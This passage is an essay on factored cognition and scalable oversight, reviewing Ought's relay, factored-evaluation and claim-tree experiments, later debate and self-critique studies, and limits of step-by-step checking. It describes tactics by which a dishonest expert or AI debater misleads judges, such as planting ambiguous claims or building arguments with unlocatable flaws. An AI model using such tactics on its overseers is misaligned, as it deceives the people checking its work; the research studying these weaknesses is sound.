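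Ought's report from the end of 2018 tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expressed confidence that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but said that the sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem. That seems right for philosophy. A reading question requires interpretation, and a sentence in one paragraph can change the meaning of another. But the test's makers know the answer, and a participant who simply read the passage could have found it in ten minutes without learning any new concepts.

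### Forty puzzles in ten-minute turns

The other experiment of 2018 did not use a tree. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the algorithmic puzzles, had the idea of having people program in relay. The first player received a puzzle, worked on it for ten minutes, and left notes and code. A second player took over for ten minutes, then a third, and so on until someone had the answer. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually call for a short program. One is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically.

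This is close to Hugh's relay with the notebook, but with a different person for each turn. Nobody told the players how to divide the work, because Ought wanted to see which strategies they would come up with. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours in total, and solved four of the problems.

Ought gave several reasons not to attribute this to the splitting. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, however long they had. Players who didn't know one another could not be sure that the code they inherited was sound, and sometimes it wasn't. It took several turns to get a feel for the game, and few people played often. Newcomers tend to push for an answer, but the group would do better if they made a small contribution and left things tidier for the next player.

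*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the same experiment but gives slightly different totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for each problem. The 281 turns gave each problem an average of 70 minutes, but fifteen of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes. Some of these relays would therefore have failed even if nothing had been lost in handing over the work. Nobody ran a rigorous comparison, so Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient than solo work for inexperienced players.

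In one relay, on a problem about prize strings, players built quickly on each other's work and had the answer after three turns. Another problem, "A Scoop of Blancmange", took 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was off by only 0.00000001. In the longest relay, 41 players spent a total of almost seven hours on a problem about pandigital step numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code recorded a number's first digit wrongly, and the program was too long and complicated for anyone to find the error in a ten-minute turn.

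An early assumption can survive in a philosophical argument in the same way, and it would be harder to suspect there. The players knew something was wrong because Project Euler had not accepted an answer. If 41 philosophers inherited the premise that A+ is at least as good as A, they would have no such external check on their conclusion.

One player wrote in a comment that some turns began with a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, the player needed the full ten-minute turn just to read it. The best turns came with a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code. Similarly, in the Gettier tree, refuting one condition took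 less understanding of the whole than seeing why they all fail.

Players learned to mark which notes were still worth reading, and spent some turns only cleaning up. One reader suggested telling one player in every few to do nothing but organise the notes. Better notes would presumably help a philosophical relay too, but it is less clear that the notes should explain as much as possible. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people passed on limited instructions for using a tool. Those who tried to convey a theory of how it worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too soon. A philosopher who inherits a persuasive theory of why earlier attempts failed may likewise stop looking for an approach that the theory doesn't cover.

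Of Ought's early tasks, the relay puzzles are probably the most like philosophical reflection, because they call for insight and later steps depend on earlier ones. But the insight is small enough that one person can usually gain it in about an hour, whereas nobody expects to understand the arguments about population ethics in that time. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment had not been especially informative about factored cognition. The groups had not found the puzzles easy, and he couldn't tell whether this was due to the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software.

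### An honest expert, a malicious expert and 650 characters

In March 2019 Ought moved from factored generation, in which people produce answers in parts, to factored evaluation, in which they judge answers in parts. In Ought's example, a participant in a generation experiment lists the nouns in a sentence. In an evaluation experiment, the participant picks the better of two possible answers, "dog" and "cat".

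Ought gave four reasons for the change:

1. Where experts can already give good answers, nobody needs to rebuild those answers out of fragments. The same goes for AI systems that developers have trained in the ordinary way.
2. Judging a solution is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku.
3. Generation needed extremely large trees for any task of interest. Experts could fill in whole branches, and an adversary could choose which branches to open up in the hope of finding one where splitting fails, but an experiment like that is already close to evaluation.
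4. A demonstration shows a model what to do, but a model that can't copy it exactly also needs to know which of its imperfect attempts are better. A judge who compares answers supplies that information.

The comparison with Sudoku fits Gettier's cases, which are quick to check, but not Williamson's proposal that knowledge has no analysis.

The new experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge has to decide what the reviewer thinks of the album, but may read at most 650 characters (roughly 110 words) and so never sees the whole review. Two experts have read all of it, and one gives an honest answer while the other gives a plausible wrong one. The judge can ask them up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert can misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appears in it.

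Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer was disappointed, and the malicious one says the reviewer liked the album with a few reservations. The judge asks for the reviewer's harshest remark about the album. The honest expert quotes a sentence that calls the songs lifeless. The malicious expert quotes a mild complaint about the cover, and says the sentence about lifeless songs refers to the band's previous album. A second judge, with the same limits as the first, must choose between the two replies. She asks for the sentence just before the disputed one. It names the new album, so she chooses the honest reply, and the first judge receives it as the answer to his question.

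Each question a judge asks starts another contest of this kind, until a judge can choose without asking anything. The hope is that a false answer at the top will need false answers below to support it, and so on down, until the malicious expert has to defend an answer that a line or two of the review plainly contradicts.

Philosophy has nothing quite like the quotations, so two experts who disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge can keep dividing their disagreement without reaching a sentence that both have to accept. The design would work better for questions about philosophical texts, such as whether Rawls thought anyone could complete wide reflective equilibrium. It might also work for parts of a dispute that depend on a proof. For most other questions, the lowest judge would have to rely on her own intuition, and a clever malicious expert would steer the contest towards questions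 on which people's intuitions mislead them.

Trees grow quickly under these rules. If every judge asks all six questions, one contest leads to 6 more, then 36, then 216. In what Ought called an extreme example, one tree ran for over two months without anyone choosing an answer at the top. By then judges had asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked through 195 assignments. A tree with only two levels of contests below the top could have that many subquestions (6 + 36).

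Ought's remedy was a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and concede to each other everywhere else. Experts who have both read a short review can probably agree on which point would settle the matter, but philosophers often can't, and much of their work is finding that point.

Participants also made careless mistakes, such as misreading a question, and a single slip could let a malicious expert win. Ought therefore planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote. Suppose a verdict depends on six answers, and each judge is wrong one time in ten. The chance that all six answers are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If three people vote on each answer, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, and the chance that all six are right rises to about 84%. But this assumes that people make mistakes independently.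 Voting does little against an argument that fools nearly everyone, as the most troublesome arguments in philosophy tend to do.

Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge once people were trying to win. The participants invented some, but many suited only Pitchfork reviews or the rules of the game. Three suggestions were more promising. Erol Can Akbaba suggested splitting each answer into separate claims and having the experts give evidence for each one. Liam Donovan suggested making the experts state how probable each answer was and which parts were likely to mislead. William Saunders wanted each expert to set out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, so that the judges could check it. Ought thought that none of these was enough by itself.

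Christiano and Saunders proposed always asking the experts which procedure the judge should use to decide between the answers. This would suit a philosophical question, where a beginner may have no idea how to proceed. But the malicious expert will recommend a bad procedure, so another judge has to choose between the two recommendations. People know some good procedures for interpreting a review, but they agree much less on how to choose between philosophical methods. If the judges on that branch choose badly, everything above it goes wrong too.

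By October 2019, more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. Showing this would require the honest expert to win consistently against a very strong opponent. Ought decided that its own staff should devise the strategies from then on, because occasional players could not spend enough concentrated time on them. It also decided to test the strategies first on trees with a single layer.

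### What the failures count against

In August 2022 John Wentworth cited the relay experiment as evidence that people are bad at splitting up problems in general, though he warned readers that the post gave his uncharitable intuitions and not his considered view. A player had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, that people used up their turns catching up or repeating work, and that eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the published account. The player's description fits the ten-page documents that another player complained about, but not the puzzle about prize strings, where players did build on each other's work.

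Wentworth based his expectations less on the experiment than on ordinary working life. For example, a business owner who doesn't know how to write a contract has to explain what she wants to a lawyer. He expected an owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them could together. People have had good financial reasons to close this gap for centuries, but they have found no general way to do it.

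An engineer in the same discussion had seen something similar in design teams. Ten people can design something better than any of them could alone, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. A problem with a laser might be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and nobody who understands only lasers will think of that. He was sure that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would ruin the project. Like the laser example, Singer's argument about the footbridge draws on more than one field.

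Someone objected that large companies achieve things that individuals can't, often because different people work on different parts. Wentworth agreed that a hundred people get more done than one, but factored cognition requires them to do so without anyone doing a large share of the work. He also agreed that some problems split well, citing assembly lines, and he was more hopeful about mathematics. But to serve as a general method, splitting has to work on nearly every subproblem, and a single one that people can't split may spoil the result.

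Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, doubted that the everyday examples carry over to it. Economists usually trace the waste in large organisations to people's differing interests, and copies of one person have the same interests. Wentworth answered that information would still be a problem. Another participant said that the people in his shared house all trusted one another, but early in the pandemic they spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. Most of the negotiation stopped once they put a price on exposing the house to infection. Dai replied that HCH has unlimited free labour, so it can exchange information even when doing so takes a lot of work. In philosophy, however, the information may be hard to condense into something like a price. For example, someone who is thinking of giving up a moral conviction can't easily send the other workers a number for how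 much she would lose by doing so.

Rohin Shah had predicted the difficulty before anyone played. He considered a puzzle that might take one person five hours, guessed that a relay would be more than 50 times slower, and concluded that it would need over 250 hours, or 1,500 players taking ten minutes each. He thought 45-minute puzzles were much more feasible, although the fifth player might ignore the others and work out the answer alone. He would have been considerably more optimistic with 30-minute turns, even on harder problems.

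Shah expected ten-minute turns to fail and still had hopes for splitting, so their failure gave him little reason to change his mind. His forecast also suggests that a lot depends on the length of a turn. Ought's 2018 experiments can't show how much, because the 90-second and ten-minute turns came with different tasks. This gap is important for philosophy, because a person can absorb much more of a body of arguments in a year than in a day or fifteen minutes, and a result for one of these lengths is weak evidence about the others.

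Shah also thought that a team of AI systems would have advantages over an office. The developer can use the same model in every position, so the team has to work out a good way of cooperating only once, and it can grow far larger than any human organisation. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation, but said that testing it on humans should then be a high priority. The point about size did not persuade him, because larger bureaucracies seem to have worse problems.

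Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, responded that people could trade examples for and against splitting forever. Byun was more interested in how researchers should learn from results, for instance by stating in advance what an experiment would show. Wentworth replied that existing examples are the easiest evidence to get, and that a long enough list of failures would be decisive. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, said that posts like Wentworth's leave other people to correct the errors and write the balanced version, though they may be an effective way to start a discussion.

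The strongest reason not to read much into the 2018 results is that Ought itself cautioned against it at the time, before Wentworth's criticism. In December 2018 it called the work "exploratory experiments", meaning that they were supposed to improve its methods and not to provide substantial evidence either way. Stuhlmüller likewise wrote that their purpose was to get feedback on the set-up, which was changing from week to week. The same caution applies equally to anyone who takes the four solved puzzles as encouragement.

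The label fits 2019 less well. Ought's goal for the first half of that year was to become able to gather substantial evidence, and it listed this goal as met in the same October report that described the unfinished tree. It published results from a further experiment, with film reviews, in January 2020. Dai later commented under Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that these results did not seem very conclusive either, and asked what had become of the work.

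Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, reports that choosing a suitable task had felt about as hard as choosing a way to split it. When an experiment failed, the staff found it hard to tell whether they should have simplified the task further or whether the method didn't work, and their findings "seemed brittle". Their tasks at least had known answers, so they could tell when an experiment had failed, whereas with a philosophical question they would often have been unsure.

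## Ought's 2020 experiment: judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's last experiment on splitting up evaluation was simpler than the contests between an honest and a malicious expert. An expert wrote out a whole argument in advance, much as William Saunders had suggested, and each judge checked one step of it instead of asking questions as before. Each argument had a fixed size, so no tree could continue for months. Saunders and five colleagues described the results in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, and Ought released the full dataset.

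### How an expert built a claim tree

An expert read a randomly chosen film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. In both cases, the expert then argued for the claim.

The argument was a claim tree, with a main claim, subclaims that support it, and quotations from the review that support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could contain only further quotations and no explanation. Each rebuttal was meant to undermine a step, for example by showing that the first expert had taken a line out of context.

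Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, the judge saw only the main claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims between the main claim and the quotations, for an average of 4.2 steps per tree. One group of judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Other judges saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. These are local checks, meaning that the person judging a step sees neither the review nor the other steps.

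Gettier's argument would fit this format well. The main claim would be that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. The subclaims would be that Smith's belief is true, that he is justified in holding it, and that he doesn't know it. A judge could check any of these subclaims by reading a few lines of the story.

### The weakest-link rule

At least four people rated each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their ratings and counted the step as valid if that value exceeded a threshold. A low percentile favours the most doubtful judges. For example, if four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, classifying a claim as true if every step in the tree was valid and as false otherwise.

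This rule works for an argument that needs all its steps, such as the proof of an impossibility theorem, but many philosophical arguments don't need all of theirs. Huemer thinks more than one independent argument counts against the intuition that the enormous population is worse. If he put them in one tree and one of them failed, the rule would reject his conclusion, even though the others might be enough to support it. The conclusion of a bad argument can also still be true.

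The rule can also be too lenient. If judges rate each of five independent steps at 80%, the weakest link is 80%, but the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Results that depend on two numbers

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had enough ratings. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

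Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision above 80%. The first three rows of the table show the results. The last three show other settings at depth 2, with counts calculated from Ought's published rates.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
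|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Calling every claim false would score an accuracy of 0.51, so 0.69 is less impressive than it sounds. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the ratings, and the top row suggests how much that can raise the scores. At depth 0, the judges had no evidence. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. With the best settings, the same judges reach an accuracy of 0.55 and perfect precision.

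The gap between depths 1 and 2 is about two trees, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths really differ. Some judges at depth 2 could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, although part of the extra text was standard wording.

A better reason for encouragement is that the weak steps appeared mostly in the trees for false claims. Nine of those trees had a step whose 25th-percentile rating was below 25%, compared with only one of the trees for true claims. People who saw a single step could therefore sometimes tell that it was bad. However, the claims favored the method. Ought's own staff wrote them, with instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best, and none required much inference from the text.

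The judges disagreed widely, and they tended to believe what they read. Most claims got an average rating above 50%, including the false ones the experts had made up. This may explain why the best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, almost the lowest rating. A tree at that depth received about 32 ratings, and roughly speaking, one rating under 23% was enough to reject it.

With film reviews, such a veto rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. In philosophy it would reject nearly everything. Temkin and Rachels would presumably give a low rating to any step that relies on transitivity, and Parfit would do the same to the claim that A+ is at least as good as A. Other judges would veto the arguments for the opposite conclusion. Raising the percentile would reduce the power of individual judges, but in the settings Ought reported, it also let more false claims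 through.

### Activists who sounded like teenagers

Ought studied individual mistakes using the setting with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 9 false claims that the judges accepted and 12 true claims that they rejected. The published precision and accuracy for that setting imply 8 accepted false claims instead of 9. With so few trees, that difference of one changes the accuracy from 0.59 to 0.57.

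One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Ebert was writing about immature people in their twenties, and several remarks in the review suggest this (one of the activists is a college graduate, for instance). No short quotation made it plain. Ought describes such cases as follows, where S is the claim, q is the quotation and t is the whole text:

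P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. In some trees a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in others the relevant context was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Suppose a review contains four separate clues that the activists are adults, and each clue halves the odds that they are at school. If the judge starts with a probability of 60%, the odds are 3 to 2. One clue reduces them to 3 to 4, or 43%, which still leaves the judge unsure. All four reduce them to 3 to 32, or about 9%.

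Huemer's case against the intuition about the enormous population has the same structure. An argument might move from "nearly everyone finds this population worse" to "it is worse" in one step. None of his five reasons to distrust the intuition is decisive, so a critic with space for only one would probably not change the judge's mind.

Ought proposed letting critics explain themselves in their own words. For the film, the critic could write that the activists are immature adults and that one has finished college. Since the judge would need a reason to believe this, Ought also suggested treating the rebuttal as a claim, with its own supporting quotations and its own rebuttal. Both changes would also help Huemer's critic, because five reasons fit into a paragraph and other workers could check each one. But while someone who reads all four clues about the activists will see that they are adults,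 two people can accept all five of Huemer's reasons and still disagree about the intuition. Even with the missing context, the judge would face much the same problem as the person at the top of the tree.

Simplifying the steps would help little in either case. The question about the activists was easy, but the judge lacked the information to answer it.

### The film that China banned

Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The expert gave four subclaims:

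1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four look relevant, and a judge who assumes they are true will probably accept the main claim. But the reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic view of history spreading, not its politics. The argument needed a subclaim linking the excitement to the political statement, and nobody had supplied one. The critic could not expose this gap, because no line in the review would show that someone else's argument was missing a step.

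By Ought's count, judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight of these errors, and seven involved both problems.

The argument from A to B in population ethics could fail in the same way. Its subclaims might be that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that everyone in B is equally well off. A judge who assumes all three will probably conclude that B is better than A, even though the argument is missing the subclaim that the populations can all be ranked against one another.

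A critic who can write freely needs only one sentence to point out the gap, so this remedy is more promising here than against Huemer's intuition. But someone still has to notice the gap, and the critic may be as likely to miss it as the judge is. Deeper trees would not help, because the extra levels support the subclaims already there.

Simpler steps might expose the gap even if nobody suspects it. If every step had to combine two statements by a named rule, a judge would find no rule that takes "A+ is not worse than A" and "B is better than A+" to "B is better than A." Proof assistants enforce this kind of requirement, and it works as long as the argument is deductive.

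Other steps are hard to judge however short they are. Transitivity takes one line to state, but philosophers who have spent years on it disagree about whether it is true. Bowkis and colleagues' example is deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is secretly scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake can invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

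### True claims that the judges rejected

The judges rejected 12 true claims, and experts' mistakes contributed to eight of those rejections. For example, some experts wrote ambiguous claims, and some wrote subclaims more specific than the quotations justified. Ought thought more feedback and review could prevent such mistakes.

In six trees the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. One review describes a woman who puts up with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her novel, until she snaps. The description makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it is much evidence of the film's quality. An expert who quotes only a few short passages will lose most of the effect.

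Williamson's view that knowledge has no analysis would probably fail in the same way, because a judge who saw only one successful theory that starts from knowledge would have little reason to accept the view.

Ought expected deeper trees to help with indirect evidence. It hoped that trees of depth 5 would reliably settle more claims than trees of depth 2, and that the method would eventually work on whole collections of books. The weakest-link rule makes this harder, because each new step is another chance to reject a true claim. If every claim above the lowest level has four subclaims, a depth-2 tree has 5 steps and a depth-5 tree has

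1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 steps

Suppose all 341 steps are sound and each has a 99% chance of passing. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the whole tree has a 0.99³⁴¹ chance of passing, or about 3%. To pass reliably, a philosophical argument of that size would need either nearly flawless judges or a rule that tolerates some failures.

### What became of the remedies

Ought had not tried any of these changes when it reported the results, and said it could not be confident they would work. It had stopped running experiments on factored evaluation around the end of 2019, which it confirmed when it introduced Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. Around the time of the AMA in August 2022, someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, apart from its use in Elicit. Byun, posting as jungofthewon, was "not sure."

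Nobody appears to have rerun the film-review experiment with the changes, but researchers have tried parts of them elsewhere. Saunders later worked at OpenAI, where he, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them.

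The evidence from hard reading questions is less encouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who had the passage in front of them answered 72.8% of questions correctly after reading arguments, and 72.2% after reading counter-arguments as well. They did best when they saw no arguments. So criticism in free prose can help someone spot a specific flaw, but it may do little for someone choosing between two plausible readings, which is closer to weighing intuitions.

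*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) combined free criticism with greater depth. One person answered an exam question, another read two such answers and wrote a critique with their own answer, a third also read two of the critiques, and so on. On 64 English reading questions, accuracy rose from 49% for the first answers to 58%, 61% and then 67%. Much of the gain came from the extra work, since a majority vote among critics reached 63% for the same total effort. When people criticised an AI model's answers to mathematics questions, the third level of criticism did slightly worse than the second. Each critic could read everything that came before, so the experiment tested depth without the local checks.

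Language models have come closer to Ought's arrangement. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a model writes one argument for a claim and one against it at depth 1. At depth 2, it also argues for and against each of those arguments. The model rates each argument while seeing only the statement that argument bears on, and a formula combines the ratings, so a single weak argument isn't enough to defeat the claim. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised or lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points. The largest model tested, GPT-4o, judged 83% of medical claims correctly at depth 1, 80% at depth 2, and 85% when asked directly.

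In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a model compare opposing arguments in pairs. Going to depth 2 lowered the accuracy of all five models on all three sets of claims. The largest model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 58.2% on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. When the researchers reran the 2024 method at both depths, the same model scored 68.4% and 68.2%, so the drop probably comes from the way ART combines its comparisons. Both papers used models that are now well behind the best ones. The models could also draw on what they already knew about a claim, whereas Ought's judges had only the few lines in front of them.

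## Whether checking every step is enough to check an argument

Ought's judges often went wrong because of something outside the step in front of them. In a formal proof, nothing outside the step matters, so local checks are enough. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published one such proof on 20 November 2026. It settles the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

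### Seventeen million lines and one short statement

A checking program takes one definition or lemma at a time and tests whether it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It uses what the earlier results state, but not why anyone wanted them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 items on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the same checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. People could not replace the checker, because even if they made only one mistake per million items, their chance of checking all 1,484,729 without a mistake would be about 23%.

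A proof assistant cannot guarantee that the theorem it checks is the one people wanted. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, calls this the one thing it cannot guarantee. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It states that all these zeros have a real part of ½, except the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone forgot to exclude the known zeros, the formal statement would be false and nobody could prove it. A more dangerous mistake is to write a statement that is trivially true, such as one about all zeros that meet some impossible condition, because the proof assistant would accept a proof of it.

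So somebody has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause, along with the statements of some related theorems in the same release. In two of the related statements, replacing "greater than" with "at least" would let in genuine zeros that the theorem is not about. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before there was any proof to fit it to. Experts vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs tests of this kind before anyone relies on it.

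This division of labour works because the statement is far shorter than the proof, and because mathematicians agree on what it should mean. In philosophy the proportions are often reversed. Most of the work on whether knowledge is justified true belief goes into saying what "knowledge" and "justified" mean. If someone wrote those definitions in Lean, the proof might take ten lines, and nearly every serious mistake would be in the definitions.

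A checked proof may also explain very little. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was an unfinished 265-page draft that reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further assumptions without proving any of them outright. Mathematicians can accept the theorem while they wait for the explanation, but a philosopher with a checked proof of a surprising moral conclusion needs to understand the argument to decide whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

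### Small doubts add up

The steps of an informal argument are usually probable and not certain. If an argument has 35 independent steps, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

A checker who can answer only yes or no will say yes to all 35 steps of an argument that is slightly more likely than not to contain a mistake. David Makinson described the same situation in 1965, and philosophers call it the preface paradox. An author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but she writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains errors. Both attitudes seem reasonable, although she can't be right about everything.

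It helps if the checkers report probabilities, but the person combining them also needs to know how the possible mistakes are related. If all 35 steps rely on the same textbook and fail only if it is wrong, the whole argument is 98% likely to be sound. If at most one of the steps can be wrong, the figure is 1 − 35 × 0.02, or 30%. Every checker reports 98% in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to know where the steps came from, which a worker also needs to know to spot circular reasoning.

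### One phrase with two meanings

Anna promised to visit a friend and stayed at home. Someone argues as follows:

1. If Anna could not have kept her promise, nobody should blame her.
2. Given her character and everything that happened that day, Anna could not have kept her promise.
3. So nobody should blame her.

The worker who checks the first step probably imagines Anna stuck in a lift, so that she would have failed however hard she tried. The worker who checks the second step thinks about causes, and takes "could not have" to mean that a person exactly like Anna, on a day exactly like that one, would always have stayed at home. Both approve their steps, and so does a third worker, who checks only whether the conclusion follows and sees the same words in both premises.

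To catch the shift, a checker would have to see both premises and how each worker interpreted them. Hugh could then send the first premise out again with the second meaning written into it. The premise would then be that blame is unfair whenever character and circumstances determine what someone does. Philosophers have disputed this for centuries, so the argument may still be sound, but nobody would accept the premise without scrutiny. Lean avoids the problem by tying each name in a proof to a single definition.

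In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe people using such shifts on purpose. A dishonest debater would say something ambiguous early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, they propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know which part of the argument is in dispute. Hugh could do the same in strong HCH by asking the copy who approved the first premise whether Anna's character would count as an excuse. But he would only think to ask if he already suspected the phrase.

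### What no step mentions

Ben promised his dying father that he would never sell the family farm. He made the promise freely, nobody has released him from it, and he can easily afford to keep the land. It seems to follow that he should keep it. Every step is true, but someone who checked only these steps would not learn that the district badly needs a hospital and that Ben's land is the only place to build it.

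This can't happen in a formal proof. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when someone adds more, so the computer can check the proof without information about what else might be true. In ethics, one more fact can overturn a conclusion even though every step is still true. A worker could repair the argument by adding the premise that nothing else matters in Ben's case, but whoever checks that premise has to know about everything else in the case.

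Some of Ought's judges missed a gap between the parts of an argument about a film, but someone reading the whole argument could have noticed it. The omission of the hospital is harder to catch, because the full transcript of the discussion about Ben doesn't mention it. The checker has to look at the district itself. To deal with true but misleading claims, Barnes and Christiano let the debaters argue, in each round, about which answer is better given everything in that round. That works if an opponent knows about the hospital and has a reason to bring it up.

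### Differences too small to notice

Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend at noon. If she arrives at noon, she keeps her promise. If arriving at a certain minute would keep the promise, arriving one minute later would surely keep it too. Repeating this step 180 times leads to the conclusion that she would keep her promise by arriving at three o'clock.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time. It differs from the argument with 35 uncertain steps because the checkers may have no doubts to report. A worker comparing 1:16 with 1:17 will say with complete confidence that the extra minute makes no difference. To see the problem, a checker needs to compare noon with three o'clock, just as a checker of the mere addition argument needs to compare the first population with the last.

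Someone who sees both ends of the argument can tell that something is wrong, but not where. Dorothy Edgington holds that each step falls very slightly short of the full truth and that the shortfalls add up. On that view, better local checks could in principle help if people could detect a shortfall of about half a percent. Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that words like "heap" have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If he is right, lateness breaks the promise at one particular minute, so exactly one of the 180 steps is false, and nobody can find it even with the whole argument in view.

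### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano met much the same difficulty in physics, though vague words were not the cause there. They were testing debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In their experiments, people played all the parts. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be about something they didn't know.

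Each debater supported an answer with a set of claims, and the other debater could object to them. The debaters then split one disputed claim into further claims, and repeated this until they reached something the judge could decide. The judge saw only one path through a large argument. Barnes and Christiano hoped this would be enough, because an honest expert would steer the debate towards the flaw.

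But a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number. The honest debater uses a standard test to show quickly that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater insists that it is prime, because it has no factors below some point X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because no one knows how to compute enough about the factors. The honest debater still can't find the false claim if the dishonest debater splits each range into smaller ones.

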